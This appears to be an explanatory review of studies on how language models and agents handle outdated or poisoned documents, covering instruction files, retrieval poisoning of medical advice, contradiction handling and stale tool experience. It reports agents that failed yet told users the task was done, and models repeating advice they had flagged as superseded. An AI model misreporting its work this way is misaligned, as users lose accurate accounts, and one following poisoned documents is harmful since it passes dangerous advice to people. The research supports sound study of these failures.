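| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| A correct standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code that showed the better practice | 33% |
| An outdated standard that contradicted the better code | 0% |

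Each condition had ten trials and more than a thousand decisions. An outdated standard was clearly worse than none, and Mohammadi and colleagues advise deleting it. But when the agents had only the code to guide them, they copied its convention in just a third of their decisions, so deleting a standard that is mostly right could do more harm than leaving one bad line in it.

The 33% also suggests that Xu and Wu's sentence did more than stop agents from following the outdated file. If that were all it did, the agents might often have fallen back on their own habits, as agents did here, instead of following the code in 91% of choices. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and Xu and Wu didn't run any projects without an instruction file.

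### What happens when the prompt says to trust the document

The poisoning experiment on outdated medical advice shows the same effect with prompts that favour the document. Ahmed and colleagues separately varied whether the prompt labelled the old recommendation as "most current" and whether it told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model lost, out of the 51 that Qwen and the 53 that Llama gave without a document.

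| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral label, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" label, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral label, the instruction changed 19 answers from right to wrong in each model and corrected none. The label alone misled Qwen considerably but had little effect on Llama, and it had almost no further effect on either model once the prompt contained the instruction. Even when the prompt had the "most current" label and only asked the models to consider the documentation, Llama lost 45% of its answers and Qwen 68% (on a slightly different set of 50 questions).

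Outside medicine, the instruction usually had a smaller effect. Compared with the labelled document alone, it raised Llama's losses from 17% to 20% in law and from 23% to 42% in platform policy. It raised losses in all eight combinations of model and subject, but only three of the increases were statistically significant on their own.

Both the instruction to follow the document and Xu and Wu's sentence state which source takes precedence when two conflict, and the models mostly followed them. The instruction to follow the document is common because developers who build a retrieval system usually want the model to rely on their documents instead of its memory. It is useful while the documents are current, but it makes an outdated document a much bigger problem.

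When Ahmed and colleagues asked the small Llama in a separate prompt to label the recommendations, it labelled every outdated one "superseded", but also many current ones. On the same test, Qwen labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations "uncertain", 10 "current" and only one "superseded". It labelled 86 of the 87 current recommendations correctly, so its "uncertain" label mostly separated outdated recommendations from current ones.

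The researchers then looked at what the models did with the same recommendations when a prompt told them to follow the document.

| Model and its label | Recommendations with this label | Correct answer lost | Gave the old recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, "uncertain" | 49 | 36 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "superseded" | 53 | 35 | 32 |

Both models usually repeated advice that they had questioned or rejected in response to the other prompt. This is limited evidence that the models fail to act on what they know, for two reasons. The label and the answer come from separate conversations, so the model had not just written "superseded" when it gave the old advice. The second prompt also told the model to follow the document.

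Llama's results do show how much the instruction mattered. When asked, it labelled all 53 of these recommendations superseded, regardless of which answering prompt came next. It then lost 16 correct answers with the neutral prompt and 35 with the instruction. Ahmed and colleagues ran these comparisons only on the two small models, so the results don't show whether a larger model would obey the instruction more often or object to it.

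### Acknowledging a contradiction and then giving bad advice

In longer conversations, a model may mention a contradiction and then make a recommendation as if it had found none. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six scripted conversations in which retrieved documents accumulate. It tested Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and used two GPT-4o models as a reference.

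In one conversation, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D and then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. In the third message, the user points out that the sources contradict each other and asks which are correct. In the fourth, the user asks for a daily dose. The researchers had added false statements to 30% of the documents, for example that the World Health Organization had confirmed complete safety. These statements had never been sound advice, so the study concerns outdated documents only indirectly.

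The table shows how often each model acknowledged a contradiction in its third answer and how often an automated judge rated its fourth answer dangerous.

| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Final advice judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43% | 94% |

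The model that acknowledged contradictions least often also gave the least dangerous advice. Within each of the four smaller models, answers that acknowledged the contradiction were about as likely to lead to dangerous advice as answers that didn't. Human raters found the same, with differences of about two percentage points or less. The user's message had already mentioned the contradiction, so a model could acknowledge it without finding anything in the documents.

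The figures for dangerous advice are much too high. The judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, agreed with human raters only slightly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12). It often labeled a discussion of a risk as a recommendation to take it. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen without any added instruction, human raters rated 15% of answers dangerous, compared with the judge's 67%.

Yu and colleagues used a different judge for the largest model, and it labeled half of all safe answers dangerous. That change could account for part of the apparent rise from 87% to 94% at that size. However, human raters found a similar pattern with model size in a smaller sample. Among the answers that acknowledged a contradiction, the share that still gave dangerous advice rose from 33% in the smallest Qwen to 54%, 77% and 91% in the larger ones, though few answers met that condition. This is some evidence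 that larger models in one older family got better at sounding balanced without giving safer advice.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the models represent the danger internally but don't use that information when they choose what to recommend. In 100 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, attention to words such as "however" and "conflicting" was two to four times as high in dangerous answers as in safe ones, so the dangerous advice wasn't simply due to a lack of attention to the contradiction. A simple classifier could also predict dangerous advice from the model's internal state one answer earlier, with up to 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was most accurate at the earliest layer, which mostly reflects the wording of the text, so it may have detected little more than the topic. Both results are correlations, and both depend on an unreliable judge's verdicts.

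The researchers also tried four additions to the prompt. The next table shows the share of final answers that the automated judge rated dangerous.

| Addition to the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 18% | 39% |
| Documents may contain errors, so evaluate each one critically | 57% | 19% | 52% |
| Express uncertainty when the evidence conflicts | 35% | 17% | 47% |
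| Earlier documents may be outdated, so prefer recently retrieved ones | 64% | 16% | 55% |
| Identify and weigh the contradictions before answering | 50% | 57% | 47% |

No added instruction helped all three models. Permission to express uncertainty nearly halved the rate for Qwen, and human raters confirmed the improvement, from 15% to 8%. For Llama, every added instruction made the judged rate worse. Some of the increases may not be real, because when a prompt leads a model to discuss risks more, the judge has more chances to misread that discussion. Human raters did not find Mistral's jump from 18% to 57%. They put its rate at 5% with that instruction and 6% without it.

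Of the instructions tested, the one to prefer recently retrieved documents is the closest to a common remedy for outdated text, but it had little effect on Qwen or Mistral. A recently retrieved document may be older than one retrieved earlier in the conversation, and in this experiment it could also contain a false statement.

Yu and colleagues tested one of these instructions, permission to express uncertainty, on two sizes of Qwen. It lowered the rate of answers judged dangerous by 48% in relative terms in the 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 7% in the 32-billion-parameter one, from 94% to 87%. The instruction clearly affected the larger model's answers, since the share acknowledging the contradiction rose from 43% to 92%. But different judges scored the two models, and a judge that labels half of all safe answers dangerous would hide much of any real improvement.

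The results were different for the GPT-4o models. When the prompt had no added instruction, the judge rated at most 0.5% of their final answers dangerous. When the prompt asked them to work through the contradictions first, the share rose to 38.9% for GPT-4o mini and 7.4% for GPT-4o. The stronger model was less affected, but the same instruction had produced the false alarm for Mistral.

### Do instructions to check work better?

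A model told to verify has to take an action, such as opening the documentation or looking at the result, rather than adopt a more careful attitude. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026; a different group from Xu and Wu) tested several such instructions on six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. The outdated context was the agent's own earlier work, which had been correct at the time.

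In each trial, the agent first completed a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail program. The researchers then changed one detail without telling the agent and gave it a similar task. For example, they renamed a calendar's `attendees` field to `guests`. If the agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request but ignored the list and stored an event without participants. The documentation was complete in some trials, but in others it left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest.

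Agents that had done no earlier task succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases with complete documentation. Agents with the outdated experience succeeded in 46%, and when they failed, they nearly always told the user that the task was done. They copied the old name from their own earlier call without being instructed to, in some trials even though the tool's current definition listed the new one. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

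So the instruction hierarchy can't fully explain why models use outdated text. A model may favor an old instruction file because of its rank, but it can also repeat an old method because the method worked.

The next table shows how often the experienced agents succeeded after the change. A dash means that the paper doesn't report the combination.

| What the researchers added | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
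|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| A version number and a notice that the service had been updated | 50% | – |
| "Check the documentation before you change data", in the system prompt | 29% | – |
| The same instruction, in the message with the new task | 99% | 25% |
| "Read back the stored result and correct any mismatch" | 91% | 69% |

(The instructions are shortened here.) The update notice included a reason for doubt and where to look, but it did not require the agents to look before acting. It raised success by only four points.

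The instruction to check the documentation worked almost perfectly next to the new request but was harmful in the system prompt, which stays in place for the whole conversation. With the instruction in the system prompt, agents consulted the documentation in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the later ones. By then they had already read the old documentation, and they seem to have treated the check as done. When the same instruction appeared next to the new request, every agent looked again. Ranking messages by authority wouldn't predict this difference, because models are supposed to give a system prompt at least as much weight as a user's message.

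The result also raises the question of whether the effect of Xu and Wu's sentence, which sits at the start of a session, would fade over several tasks. They tested it on only one feature request per session. Its effect might last longer than that of an instruction to check, because the agent only has to choose between two sources it has already seen, without taking an extra step.

Checking the documentation helps only if it contains the answer. When it didn't, every agent still searched it, and the success rate stayed at 25%. Reading back the result worked better in those cases because the stored event or task showed what the request had done. The agents usually made the old mistake first, then saw it and corrected it.

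Agents that noticed a problem here corrected it much more reliably than those in Xu and Wu's projects. In 97 runs, an agent used the old form and then looked at the stored result without being told to, and 94 of those runs succeeded. This is probably because the user's request showed that the stored result was wrong, since the user had asked for two participants and the stored event had none. With `print` and `logging`, both versions of the program work, and the request doesn't specify which one the user wants.

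Simply showing the result to agents was less effective. When the calendar returned the stored event after each request, success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent didn't try again after receiving a record that showed the wrong result.

An example of checking can work almost as well as an instruction. In some trials, the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step in which the agent read back the result. The models copied that step in 84% of the later tasks and succeeded in 88%. When the researchers left that step out, the models succeeded in 58%.

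Checking takes more computation, even when nothing has changed. When the experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation raised the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of input text by 40%. After a change, reading back and correcting results took 6.5 calls with complete documentation and 10.6 without it, compared with about 3 when the experience was still valid.

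Xu and colleagues pool these results over the six models and don't rank the models by general strength. The models' habits differed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result without being instructed to and nearly always recovered, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling never read results back when the documentation was complete. An instruction to verify also reduced errors in the earlier experiment, which gave 14 models altered tool results. But no published test seems to give weaker and stronger models from one family the same outdated document and the same instruction to verify it, so it remains unclear whether stronger models need the instruction less or carry it out better.
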